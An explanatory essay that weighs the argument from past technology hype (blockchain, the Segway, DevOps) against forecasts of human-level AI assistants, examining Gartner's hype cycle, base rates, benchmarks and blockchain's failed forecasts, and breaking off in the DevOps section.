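# AI and earlier technology hype: are forecasts of human-level assistants overstated?

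## The argument from past hype

A human-level AI assistant is a computer system that does the work of a competent human assistant or remote employee. Estimates of when such systems will arrive range from next year to never. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave one of the nearest dates for something still more demanding. In November 2026, all of these forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI 2027 scenario, thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would more likely than not arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

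Many people in the technology business hear forecast dates for human-level assistants and think of blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep without a central authority, or of DevOps, in which the same teams write and run software. Promoters sold both as revolutions. People who lived through those years and similar ones often conclude that the dates for AI are exaggerated too, and call them hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, treats hype as overpromising about the future that comes with rising attention and expectations, is often followed by disappointment, and sometimes leads to a breakthrough.

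### The steps and the people who take them

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Promoters of earlier technologies said that these would transform every industry, or daily life.
2. Most of those technologies disappointed.
3. Promoters now talk about AI in the same way.
4. So the near dates for human-level assistants are exaggerated.

Gediminas Lipnickas (2025), in *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, makes the comparison in most detail. He lectures in marketing at the University of South Australia, and his essay, reprinted in Asia Times, is mostly about companies. In 2017 the soft drinks firm Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares rose 400% overnight, though it had no blockchain product. In 2023 the media company BuzzFeed announced that AI would write quizzes and other content, and its shares more than doubled. The payments firm Klarna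 replaced 700 workers with a chatbot, but customer satisfaction fell, and in 2025 it was hiring people again. Lipnickas blames executives who overpromise under pressure from investors, look only at the short term and roll out untested systems.

These examples show how firms behave. BuzzFeed's share price is evidence about investors, and only the cases of Klarna and CNET, a technology news outlet that published error-ridden AI articles, are evidence about what the software could do at the time. Lipnickas grants that AI has "real, transformative potential". He thinks the most likely outcome is people working with AI, and he gives no dates.

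A February 2026 column in the British magazine Prospect discusses the Segway, the metaverse (Meta's virtual world, entered through a headset) and cryptocurrency before turning to AI. Before the public had seen the Segway, a self-balancing scooter, Steve Jobs called it as big a deal as the personal computer, and the investor John Doerr thought it might be bigger than the internet. It ended up carrying tourists and airport police. The column explains such predictions by incentives. Doerr had invested $38 million in the Segway. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail, so a wrong prediction does little harm to the person who made it. Promoters also like the idea that a technology spreads by itself once it exists, because it makes their product look inevitable. The columnist says that machine learning is transforming virtually every industry, but doubts particular visions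 of AI, such as the company that one person runs with an army of AI agents.

Neither essay quite reaches the conclusion about dates. Matt Asay, a columnist at the trade publication InfoWorld, did reach it in August 2024. He named blockchain, web3 and serverless computing as earlier overhyped technologies and wrote that AI had entered its "trough of disillusionment", the low point of the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner draws for new technologies. He also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, was nowhere near. Diomidis Spinellis puts the point more briefly, as "AGI is always one year away", in *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026).

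Another version of the argument draws on AI's own past rather than on blockchain. In *Will artificial intelligence ever live up to its hype*, an essay first published in Scientific American, John Horgan recalls editing an article in 1984 in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Instead, funding slumped. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column, Haigh (2025) finds that disappointment was the main theme of the field's history up to the early 2000s, apart from a brief boom in the 1980s. These cases are closer than the Segway, since Hayes-Roth was wrong about the timing of much the same thing that forecasters promise now.

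Experience of earlier technology waves does not determine a person's view of AI. In *What Eighteen Years of Platform Builds Taught Me About AI Hype*, Ryan de Melo says that people overclaimed big data, mobile, microservices, cloud and AI agents by an order of magnitude each, yet he still calls AI a bigger deal than any of the others. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 briefing for policymakers from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, responds directly to the argument from past hype. It argues that AI differs in kind from the metaverse or blockchain because it produces cognitive work, helps to develop its own successors, and reaches users over existing networks, and because one model can switch from legal briefs to images when its instructions change. These differences are reasons to doubt the comparison, but they do not establish when human-level assistants will arrive either.

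### Too near, or too far away

Calling a forecast of human-level assistants "overstated" requires saying whether it put their arrival too early or too late. A forecast of 2027 would be too early if the assistant arrived in 2045, and a forecast of 2060, or never, would be too late if it arrived in 2029. Either error can hurt someone who relies on the forecast to plan a career or a budget.

The argument from past hype addresses only the first mistake, but people who make the argument usually go further than "later than you think". Asay added "possibly never", and Horgan guessed, and hoped, that machines would never equal human intelligence. These are forecasts too, and strong ones, but a forecast of "never" can't be confirmed by any date. An online post from April 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, is better in this respect because its forecast can be checked on the day it names.

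DirectIndustry (2024) argues against the AI companies with futurologist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. *Five Technology Shifts In* (2026), a software veteran's article for DevOps.com, makes a similar point about the writer's colleagues. It says that engineers who had bad experiences with an earlier wave of technology, such as one who lost a year by moving to the cloud too early, now dismiss AI coding tools. The article warns against adopting tools too late, but it does not predict when AI will match a human employee.

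### Three levels of assistant

Much of the disagreement over dates arises because people have different machines in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about AI forecasts in general in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *The Cycle of AI*, Justin Skycak mocks the recurring belief that a "Jarvis-level" AI is about to arrive. Jarvis, the fictional butler program in the Iron Man films, chats, runs errands, does engineering and operates machinery. It helps to consider these abilities separately.

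A *conversational assistant* talks in ordinary language and remembers context. For example, when a father asks it for a birthday party menu, it leaves out peanuts because he mentioned his daughter's allergy last month.

A *task assistant* completes multi-step tasks on a computer. If a user asks it to move Thursday's dental appointment to a morning next week, it opens the clinic's website, compares the free slots with the user's calendar, books one, cancels the old appointment and reports back. Engineers use the term "agent" for a system that uses tools such as a browser in this way. De Melo describes the underlying ability as reading a messy instruction, planning a few steps, calling a tool, looking at the result and adjusting. He says that models can now do this, but he rejects the sales story of an "autonomous digital employee".

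A *remote-worker assistant* is an AI that does a remote professional's work at comparable cost. For example, a bookkeeper who works from home for a small firm closes the accounts each month, chases missing invoices, notices when a supplier has billed twice, and knows when to bother the owner. An AI is at this level if the owner could hand it the whole job for about what she charges and supervise it no more closely than he supervises her. The definition includes cost because nobody would hire a system that did her job for ten times her fee, however impressive it was.

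Physical help, such as carrying shopping upstairs, is a separate matter because it requires a robot, which has its own costs and safety problems. The lack of robots in most homes is not evidence about whether software can do bookkeeping.

The milestones in published forecasts often don't match any of these levels. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A system could reach that milestone and still do other work, such as bookkeeping, poorly.

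### Capability, deployment and price

Capability is what a system can do when tested, and deployment is how much people and organisations use it in ordinary work. The Segway balanced and carried people as its inventor promised, but it lacked users. Prospect's columnist says much the same of the metaverse and cryptocurrencies, which generally "function as intended" but haven't transformed society for the better. The argument from past hype is weaker if the earlier disappointments were mostly failures of deployment. They would then be little evidence of whether AI will reach a given capability by a given year, though they may be good evidence of how slowly offices will adopt it.

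Deployment can also outpace capability. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, when it was at most a conversational assistant. More often, practical obstacles slow deployment. According to The Agile Admin's *AI and DevOps Maturity* (2026), most attendees at a DevOps conference in Austin were using AI in some way, but over half of those who answered a quick survey named security as their main worry about agents. De Melo lists more mundane obstacles that will probably last longer: permissions, stale data, audit trails, and failed tool calls.

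The two are not always easy to separate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than test results suggest. On his reading, the length of task that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from test results implied. His criticism is about capability, but as measured on messy work instead of tidy problems. Claims about what an AI "can do" should therefore state the conditions of the test.

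Whether AI shares are overpriced is a separate question from whether AI will be transformative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that internet technology was transformative even though many internet stocks of the late 1990s cost more than any plausible earnings could justify. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI’s double bubble trouble* quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, as expecting both that AI will transform the economy and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". A crash would confirm his prediction about losses without settling whether AI will transform the economy.

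### Medians, base rates and benchmarks

A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose someone gives a remote-worker assistant a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2036. Her median is the end of 2029, so she thinks the assistant is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. An arrival in 2034 would not show that she had forecast badly, because that would take many such forecasts, most of them missing in the same direction.

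Forecasters also revise their medians. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. And headlines can make small differences between forecasts look large. Lifland and colleagues call a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, whereas Mowshowitz puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under", so their estimates may be only a few percentage points apart.

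A *base rate* is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If 8 of 40 technologies that promoters called revolutionary had proved to be, the base rate would be 20%. The claim that most hyped technologies disappoint is a base-rate claim, though people who make it usually haven't counted the cases. It depends heavily on who chooses them. In *Hype is a Business Tool*, Scott Jenson (2025) lists quadraphonic stereo, 3D printing, virtual reality, 3D television, crypto and NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership). De Melo cites mobile and cloud. Someone who read only Jenson's list would expect AI to disappoint, while someone who read only De Melo's would expect it to be oversold and then come into widespread use.

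A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores can overstate a system's ability. Asay cites a study of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose training data stopped in 2021. Its success rate on easy programming problems fell from 89% to 52% when the problems were newer than its training data, and on hard ones from 40% to 0.66%. This is good evidence that the older scores partly reflected familiarity with the problems. It is weaker evidence for Asay's broader claim that language models cannot reason, since the study covers a single model that was already out of date when he wrote. Benchmarks may also test the wrong tasks. Critics quoted by the Centre for Future Generations observed that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

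### What each kind of evidence can test

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data on hype cycles | Whether most heavily promoted technologies disappointed | Whether AI belongs with them |
| Histories of blockchain and DevOps | Whether the technology failed to work, or worked and found few uses | Whether AI will go the same way |
| AI's users, revenue and spending | Whether AI's deployment looks like that of the disappointments | When a given capability will arrive |
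| Tests of assistants | Which of the three levels AI has reached, and how fast it is improving | Whether the pace will hold, and how results carry over to ordinary work |
| Past forecasts that have come due | Whether people who gave near dates, or distant ones, tended to be wrong | Whether today's forecasters share the fault |
| Surveys of experts | What informed people expect, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right |

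Few people dispute that promoters talk about AI as they once talked about blockchain. How much we can learn about AI from this depends on why they do it. Talking Points Memo's *Remember the Metaverse?* traces three decades of booms and busts to too much capital chasing too few productive investments. If that is the cause, investors with money to place will promote any new technology in much the same way, whether or not it works.

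## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

When Asay wrote that AI had entered its trough of disillusionment, he was referring to a stage of Gartner's hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the firm, drew the first one in 1995. According to the encyclopedia article *Gartner hype cycle*, she drew it for a one-off report, but clients and other analysts liked it so much that Gartner made it an annual publication. The argument from past hype relies on something like this curve, since it assumes that big promises are usually followed by disappointment.

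### A curve of expectations

The line climbs steeply, drops, and then rises gently to a level stretch. On the page for its 2026 chart of AI agents, Gartner (2026) divides it into five phases:

1. *Innovation trigger*: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. *Peak of inflated expectations*: more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it does what they need.
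3. *Trough of disillusionment*: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and a low return on their money.
4. *Slope of enlightenment*: early adopters see some benefits, and others start to learn how to fit the technology to their own organisations.
5. *Plateau of productivity*: more users see benefits in practice, and the technology goes mainstream.

Gartner says that a technology often takes three to five years to travel the whole way, though "some fall off along the way".

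The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle measures expectations, not performance. Suppose a hospital buys software that transcribes doctors' notes with one error per page, after a salesman promised none. The software works as well as it did when the hospital bought it, but the hospital now expects less of it. If enough hospitals lower their expectations, the technology moves down Gartner's curve, even if the software is improving. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the model to two separate theories, one about bursts of expectation and one about the S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Gartner combines both in a single line, which may be why people mistake the trough for a technical failure.

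Gartner's analysts draw on research, surveys, and conversations with suppliers and clients to place a technology on the hype cycle. Each phase has its own signs in the market, investment, and adoption, according to Gartner (2010). The analysts also estimate how many years a technology needs to reach the plateau. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* mentions more than 130 charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations.

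Every Gartner hype cycle chart uses the same curve. Analysts choose where on the curve to place each technology, but they have no way to record that it took a different path. A technology that spread without a boom or a slump would still appear on the slope or plateau after the trough, as if it had been through both. A single chart therefore can't show whether technologies follow the curve. Testing that requires tracking their positions from year to year or comparing them with data from outside Gartner.

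### Checks against the record

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) traces technologies through the old charts, beginning with Fenn's first. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures with twenty years in technology products and marketing, wrote it after searching for an earlier review and finding nothing useful. Some entries on the first chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become ordinary by 2016, while emergent computing had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had looked almost mature in 1995 but took decades more to get there, far longer than three to five years.

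Icon Ventures concluded that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well" over the two decades. Mullany found that few technologies had travelled through an identifiable hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 early in their spread. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary on a networking blog, adds that many technologies die, others progress unnoticed, and people sometimes have the right idea but build it badly. Mullany relied on his own judgment of which technologies were important, and another reader might have chosen differently. Still, his finding about missed technologies is awkward for Gartner, because its charts are meant to identify important technologies early.

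*Gartner hype cycle* quotes an August 2024 estimate by The Economist that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies move from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. The magazine adds that many others come into wide use without these swings, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment do not recover.

Academic researchers have mostly studied fewer technologies in more detail. Steinert and Leifer, at Stanford, reviewed Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they counted news articles and internet searches and compared the counts with Gartner's placements. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged it to adopt a mathematical model so that analysts could place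 technologies by measurement. Three technologies are too few to refute a general pattern, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on how many they checked.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles, and their results did not agree with Gartner's reports. They kept the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, but proposed studying such episodes within ordinary life-cycle models of technology instead of assuming that every technology must go through one. Consistent with this, *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) found that patterns of hype varied a lot across internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, as did each field's ability to cope with disappointment.

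So booms and slumps in expectations do happen, but the full five-phase journey is the exception.

### What "six in ten" implies

The Economist's two figures can be combined. Take 100 breakthrough technologies. If a fifth complete the whole path, 20 of them fall into the trough and climb out to widespread use. If only four in ten of those that enter the trough ever rise, then 20 is four tenths of the number that entered, so 50 entered and 30 stayed down. The other 50 never had a slump of this kind. (This assumes that every technology that rises again reaches wide use. If some stall halfway, more than 50 entered.)

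The argument from past hype rests on the premise that most heavily promoted technologies disappointed. In these figures, 30 in 100 boomed, crashed and did not recover. For "most" to be true, more than 20 of the 50 without a slump must have disappointed in some other way, which is uncertain given The Economist's remark that lots of technologies spread without dramatic ups and downs. The figures therefore don't establish the premise, though it may well be right, especially if a technology that recovered after ten bad years still counts as a disappointment.

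If we know only that a technology is already in the trough, we should give it about a 40% chance of recovery. A sceptic about generative AI can reasonably start from that estimate.

The 40% recovery figure is probably somewhat low, because some technologies counted as failures may have recovered later. A technology that fell in 2022 had only two years to recover before The Economist published. Anyone who took the 1995 chart at face value would have thought speech recognition a failure for a long time. WHYY's *Believe the hype*, in which Gartner analyst Hung LeHong explains the chart, describes technologies lingering in the trough for years while a few believers work on a second version.

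The share also depends on which technologies Gartner chose to list. If its analysts overlooked ten technologies that slumped and then recovered, adding them would raise the share to 30 out of 60, or half. If they had instead listed ten more fads that never recovered, the share would fall to 20 out of 60, or a third. Gartner probably did overlook some recoveries, since Mullany found that it missed many important technologies.

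A technology can disappear from Gartner's charts because it failed, succeeded or was relabelled, so anyone counting outcomes has to decide which happened in each case. BigDATAwire reported that the 2025 chart for emerging technologies dropped generative AI, prompt engineering, multiagent systems and several other AI entries from the previous year, though generative AI had not died out. AI cloud services left Gartner's AI chart that same summer because they had become ordinary.

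Even with a perfect count of the technologies that follow the hype cycle, we could not predict when a human-level assistant will arrive. In the cycle, a technology "rises again" when organisations come to find it worth having. Companies could come to see generative AI that way in 2028 with models no better than today's, if they learned to use them well. An assistant that can do a remote worker's job might arrive long before or long after that.

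Gartner has put human-level AI on its hype cycle charts. In 2016 it listed "general purpose machine intelligence" as more than ten years from the plateau, according to The Digital Speaker's *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (2016). In 2025, BigDATAwire reported, artificial general intelligence moved backward on the curve, and Gartner still gave it ten years or more. The first estimate puts the plateau after 2026, and the second puts it in 2035 or later. Both concern mainstream use, which could come years after a laboratory had built such a system. Because "more than ten years" could mean eleven years, fifty or never, it is of little help to someone planning a career.

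### Why promoters keep producing peaks

Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant who taught the economics of new technologies at the National University of Singapore, offers an explanation of why expectations so often exceed results. His 2019 essay, *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, starts from the economist Robert Shiller's account of stock market bubbles, in which prices rise, the media explain the rise with a story, the story draws in more buyers, and the higher prices seem to confirm it. Funk thinks stories about new technologies spread in much the same way, and he lists the people who gain by spreading them.

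Venture capitalists have persuaded governments and universities to measure success by start-ups and funding. Consultants, whose numbers have grown fivefold since 1970, need clients to believe that their current strategies will soon be obsolete. University press offices hint that a product is close when the researchers know it is years away. Business schools sell entrepreneurship courses, and the number of such programmes grew from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. Technology websites depend on page views, and some of what they publish is advertising presented as news. Funk says that when one technology fails, the same people move on to the next, as train enthusiasts went from magnetic levitation to hyperloop, a system of levitating pods in a tube with most of the air removed.

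Funk also describes how forecasts go wrong. The McKinsey Global Institute extrapolated from the reported success of two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Nest Labs, to a 10% cut in the energy use of whole countries. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a nanotechnology market worth $1 trillion by 2015. When he wrote, the market for nanotechnology's most promoted materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was far below $5 billion.

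Most of these incentives exist whether or not a technology works. Consultants, for example, need clients even in years with few good inventions. If promoters praise promising and hopeless technologies in about the same tone, their praise should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a technology will succeed. That is a reason to ignore a chief executive's excitement about AI, whereas the argument from past hype counts it as evidence against AI.

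Three years before ChatGPT was released, Funk suggested judging AI by its similarity to Big Data, the earlier fashion for analysing very large data sets, and thought the comparison pointed to pessimism. His account of who produces hype may still be right, but it did not help him much in judging AI.

### Where Gartner has put AI

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Gartner (2023) put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at the peak of its chart for emerging technologies. It projected "transformational benefit" within two to five years, or between 2025 and 2028. ITP's *GenAI disillusion sets in, but new AI innovations creating buzz* reported that by the middle of 2024 generative AI had passed the peak on another Gartner chart and was heading for the trough. Yet on 20 August 2024, the month of Asay's column, Gartner (2024) still had it at the peak on a chart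 for finance departments.

Generative AI reached the trough on Gartner's AI hype cycle chart in 2025. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports that companies had spent an average of about $1.9 million each on generative AI in the previous year, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were happy with the results. This finding concerns returns on spending, and it might have been the same with much better models if company data were equally messy. Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak, citing "speculative promises".

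Generative AI stayed in the trough in 2026, even though Gartner expected the market for generative AI models to more than double that year. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* reports both the placing and the growth forecast of 117%, up from an earlier 110%. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, none of the 30 technologies on Gartner's chart of generative AI had reached the plateau, although Gartner judged that applications such as coding helpers had already won more than half of their target market, a share most people would call mainstream.

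Agents were still at the peak in 2026. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* says that most agents in use do narrowly defined jobs and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses. Gartner's Japanese chart for cloud and AI that September, described by ITmedia (2026), also put "frontier AI", the most advanced models, at the peak. Those models are generative AI, and most of today's agents run on them. In one year, the same technology was therefore in the trough as "generative AI" and at the peak as "agents" and "frontier AI", so a claim that AI "is in the trough" needs to specify the chart, the year and the label.

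In its article on the October 2026 edition of the AI chart, Gartner turned to control and cost. It said that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves, and it expected many agent projects to be cancelled. Most of this is about deployment, but reliability also depends partly on capability. An assistant that books the wrong appointment one time in ten has a technical fault.

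### A guide for buyers

Gartner presents the curve to clients as an aid to timing rather than a law of technology. It says the charts can help them avoid adopting a technology too early or too late, or abandoning it too soon or keeping it too long. It suggests that a client who accepts risk might buy early, while a more moderate one would first insist on a sound cost-benefit analysis. The speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* rejects the description of the trough as a "dark, dangerous place" and calls it the stage at which people learn how to make something work, or find that it doesn't.

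This answers part of the criticism. A company that reads "peak" as a warning to ask for proof before it signs a contract may save money, even if only a fifth of technologies complete the path. It also means that Gartner does not support the claim that the trough is a sign AI is failing. The reply is weaker for a buyer in the trough, who has to decide whether this technology is one of the four in ten that recover, because the curve looks the same either way. Gartner calls the chart an "objective map", but the legal notice on the same page says its publications consist of opinions.

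Funk's essay is more useful here because it offers questions for distinguishing between technologies. He asks whether working installations exist and what their customers say, how costs compare with those of the older technology, whether cost and performance are measurably improving, how similar technologies fared, and where further improvement would come from. Computer chips had done well on this test for fifty years, but ride-sharing did badly in 2019. It used the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis, so Funk saw no reason for its costs to fall.

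Gartner's old charts are still a good record of what excited suppliers and customers in a given year. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that in August 2016 Gartner had machine learning at the peak and blockchain close behind. A buyer could not have learned from those positions that machine learning would lead to ChatGPT six years later, or how blockchain would turn out.

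## What became of blockchain and DevOps

Blockchain was close to the peak of Gartner's chart for emerging technologies in August 2016. A contributor to DEVOPSdigest's *2016 DevOps Predictions* noted that Gartner's 2015 chart for the automation of IT operations had DevOps at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", and called that a fair assessment. Read as a forecast, Gartner's curve implied much the same future for both. Ten years later, most people who make software work in ways that DevOps promoters recommended, while blockchain is used mostly for cryptocurrencies.

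### A record book with many copies

A blockchain is a record book that doesn't need a bank to keep it, because many computers each hold a copy. Suppose Ann pays Ben five coins. She announces the payment to the network, the computers check that she has five coins to spend, and one of them adds the payment to a new page, or block. Each block contains a short fingerprint computed from the block before it. If Ann later edits her own copy to erase the payment, the fingerprints stop matching and the other computers ignore her version.

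A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a record since it was entered, but it can't show that the record is accurate. The projects that Lipnickas lists in Asia Times include attempts to track pet food ingredients. If a supplier falsely enters "salmon, Norway", the blockchain preserves the false entry. Somebody still has to inspect the fish, and the buyer has to trust the inspector.

Promoters saw blockchain as more than a better way to keep records. In the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a council of software executives and academics wrote that blockchain "replaces the need for third-party institutions to provide trust" in finance, contracts and voting. They hoped for better property records in poorer countries and for contracts, written as code, that would pay out automatically. Two years later, the Forum published a white paper by Don and Alex Tapscott. The Forum's press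 release, *Blockchain* (2017), announced that the technology could soon start an internet era "even more disruptive and transformative than the current one". That claim can't be tested because it gives no date.

### Ten per cent of world GDP

The council did put a number and a date on another claim, that blockchains would store 10% of global gross domestic product (GDP). This was one of 21 changes in a March 2015 survey, which asked executives and experts in information technology when each change would reach the mainstream and drew 816 responses. The council's starting figure indicates that it meant the value held on blockchains would equal 10% of a year's GDP. It put the worth of all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of a world GDP of about $80 trillion. To reach 10%, the share had to grow 400-fold.

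The average answer was 2027, but the council calculated it without the respondents who answered "never". It also reported that 57.9% of respondents chose ten years or less, so the median answer was 2025 or earlier. Of the 21 changes, fewer respondents expected only one by 2025, an AI machine on a company's board of directors. By contrast, 85.5% expected one in ten pairs of reading glasses to be online by then.

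The date shifted as people repeated it. Deloitte's *Blockchain*, a consultancy's sales page, said that a majority expected at least 10% by 2025, which is a fair reading of the survey. But the World Economic Forum's *Technology Tipping Points* (2016), the programme for its own meeting in Tianjin, said that the experts expected it by 2020. This was seven years before the survey's average answer, and the programme gave no reason for the difference.

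For a while, the forecast seemed roughly right. A 400-fold rise in ten years requires growth of about 82% a year, or a 66-fold rise after seven years. In March 2022, Gartner (2022) valued the cryptocurrency market at about $2 trillion, a hundred times the council's 2015 figure, although the earlier figure covered only bitcoin.

The growth didn't continue. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that bitcoin fell below $50,000 in December 2026, a two-year low. There can never be more than 21 million bitcoins, so at that price they are worth at most $1.05 trillion in total. Ten per cent of world GDP would be $8 trillion even if the economy had not grown since 2015. Bitcoin alone would reach that only at about $380,000 a coin, a price it has never come near, and other assets on blockchains have not made up the difference. The forecast failed for 2020 and 2025, and it will almost certainly fail for 2027.

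Even the $2 trillion in 2022 was mostly the market value of coins. The respondents could therefore have been right about the number while the council was wrong about property records and contracts.

The survey also asked when a government would first collect tax through a blockchain. The average answer was 2023, and 73.1% of respondents expected it by 2025. Whether it happened depends on what counts as collecting tax through a blockchain. People will disagree, for example, about a bitcoin payment that a payment company converts to dollars before the tax office receives it.

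### Gartner's trillions

In June 2019, Gartner (2019) forecast that blockchain would add slightly more than $176 billion of business value by 2025 and over $3.1 trillion by 2030. In October, Gartner (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion forecast but expected half of it, $1.55 trillion, by 2025, almost nine times the June figure. The two forecasts may define business value differently, for instance as the value added in one year or the total over several, but neither announcement includes a definition. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore disagree about whether the forecasts were right, even if they looked at the same companies in 2025.

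The June figures also imply that the value would grow by more than 75% every year from 2025 to 2030. Most of the forecast value therefore lay more than a decade away, too far off to check soon. Yet the trillions alone give a misleading picture of the June announcement, in which the Gartner analyst Adrian Lee was cautious about blockchain. He said that many chief information officers overestimated what it could do for them in the short term, that sellers failed to explain what it added to existing processes, and that he expected no single platform to dominate within five years.

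Gartner's *Blockchain Technology*, an undated page for clients, also forecast that by 2023 blockchain would support the movement and tracking of $2 trillion of goods and services a year. This total is also hard to count. If a shipping company records a container both on a blockchain and in its ordinary database, it is unclear whether blockchain has "supported" the whole value of the cargo.

Lee's announcement also included a forecast that by 2021 companies would need to replace 90% of their existing blockchain platforms within 18 months to stay competitive and secure. This may be the origin of a statistic that is now repeated as fact. Lipnickas writes, without giving a source, that about 90% of companies' blockchain projects had failed by mid-2019. The percentage and the date both match Gartner's announcement, but Gartner was predicting that platforms would go out of date, which doesn't mean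 that the projects using them had failed.

Gartner's surveys of chief information officers, the people who would have had to buy blockchain, are better evidence of weak demand. Between 2016 and 2021, when blockchain's promoters were loudest, an average of 45% of respondents said their organisation had no interest in it.

Investors were easier to impress. Besides the soft drinks firm that renamed itself Long Blockchain, Lipnickas mentions Kodak, whose shares soared after it announced a vaguely described cryptocurrency called KodakCoin. These examples don't show how shares usually moved when a company announced a blockchain plan, because people retell good stories like these and rarely mention the announcements that investors ignored.

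### What survived of blockchain

Cryptocurrency's early supporters wanted to use it for micropayments, such as ten cents to read one newspaper article, without a company in the middle. Prospect's columnist explains that high transaction costs made this impractical, since nobody pays a dollar in fees to spend ten cents. Supporters then recast crypto as "digital gold", something to hold in case the banks collapse. The columnist, a self-described crypto-sceptic, concedes that some currencies have kept their value, despite violent swings, while millions of other projects collapsed or turned out to be scams.

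Blockchain has other uses. Lipnickas names tokenisation, in which a digital token on a blockchain represents a share or part of a building so that people can trade it faster and more cheaply. Gartner counted nearly $30 billion of bitcoin held by states and companies in 2022. Prospect's columnist lists illicit payments and bribery as further uses, and cites a New York Times estimate that Donald Trump's family has made more than $850 million from crypto deals.

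Blockchain's failure was partly one of capability and partly one of deployment. The fees that ruled out micropayments were a technical shortcoming, and Lipnickas says the technology wasn't ready and often didn't match companies' problems. A faster or cheaper blockchain would not have fixed that mismatch. The pet food company, for example, needed honest suppliers. Blockchain's history is therefore weak evidence that promoters exaggerate what a technology can do, and stronger evidence that they exaggerate how many people need it.

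### Releasing software in small pieces

Companies used to have developers write software and hand it to a separate operations staff, who installed it on the servers and were on call at night in case it broke. Developers wanted to make changes that operations staff wanted to avoid. Promoters of DevOps, a name that dates from around 2009, proposed that the two groups share responsibility for each release, automate testing and installation, and release often.

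In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who wrote several books promoting DevOps, describes how companies released software before it. A release could involve hundreds of manual steps, many of them risky, and caused so much chaos that companies dared to do it only once a year. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) grew out of surveys that Kim began working on in 2013 with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. Kim says the 2013 research showed that several releases a day was "not a crazy idea", and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more frequent releases.

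Each release can break something, but frequent releases tend to contain fewer changes, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find. If a shop's website stops taking payments after a release with 300 changes, somebody has to work out which one is to blame. With only one change in the release, the team would know the cause at once and could remove it.

DORA measures how well a team does this in five ways:

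- *Lead time for changes*: how long a change takes to get from the shared store of code, once a programmer has committed it there, to the system that customers use.
- *Deployment frequency*: how many releases a team makes in a given period, or how long it waits between them.
- *Failed deployment recovery time*: how long the team takes to recover when a release fails and needs immediate attention.
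- *Change fail rate*: the share of releases that need immediate attention afterwards.
- *Rework rate*: the share of releases that the team had not planned and made only because of an incident in the live system.

The first three measure throughput and the last two measure instability. If a team makes 40 releases in a month and four need immediate intervention, its change fail rate is 10%. If six of the 40 were unplanned repairs after incidents, its rework rate is 15%. According to *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, engineering managers have reported four of these metrics to their boards for about a decade, and DORA added the rework rate in 2024.

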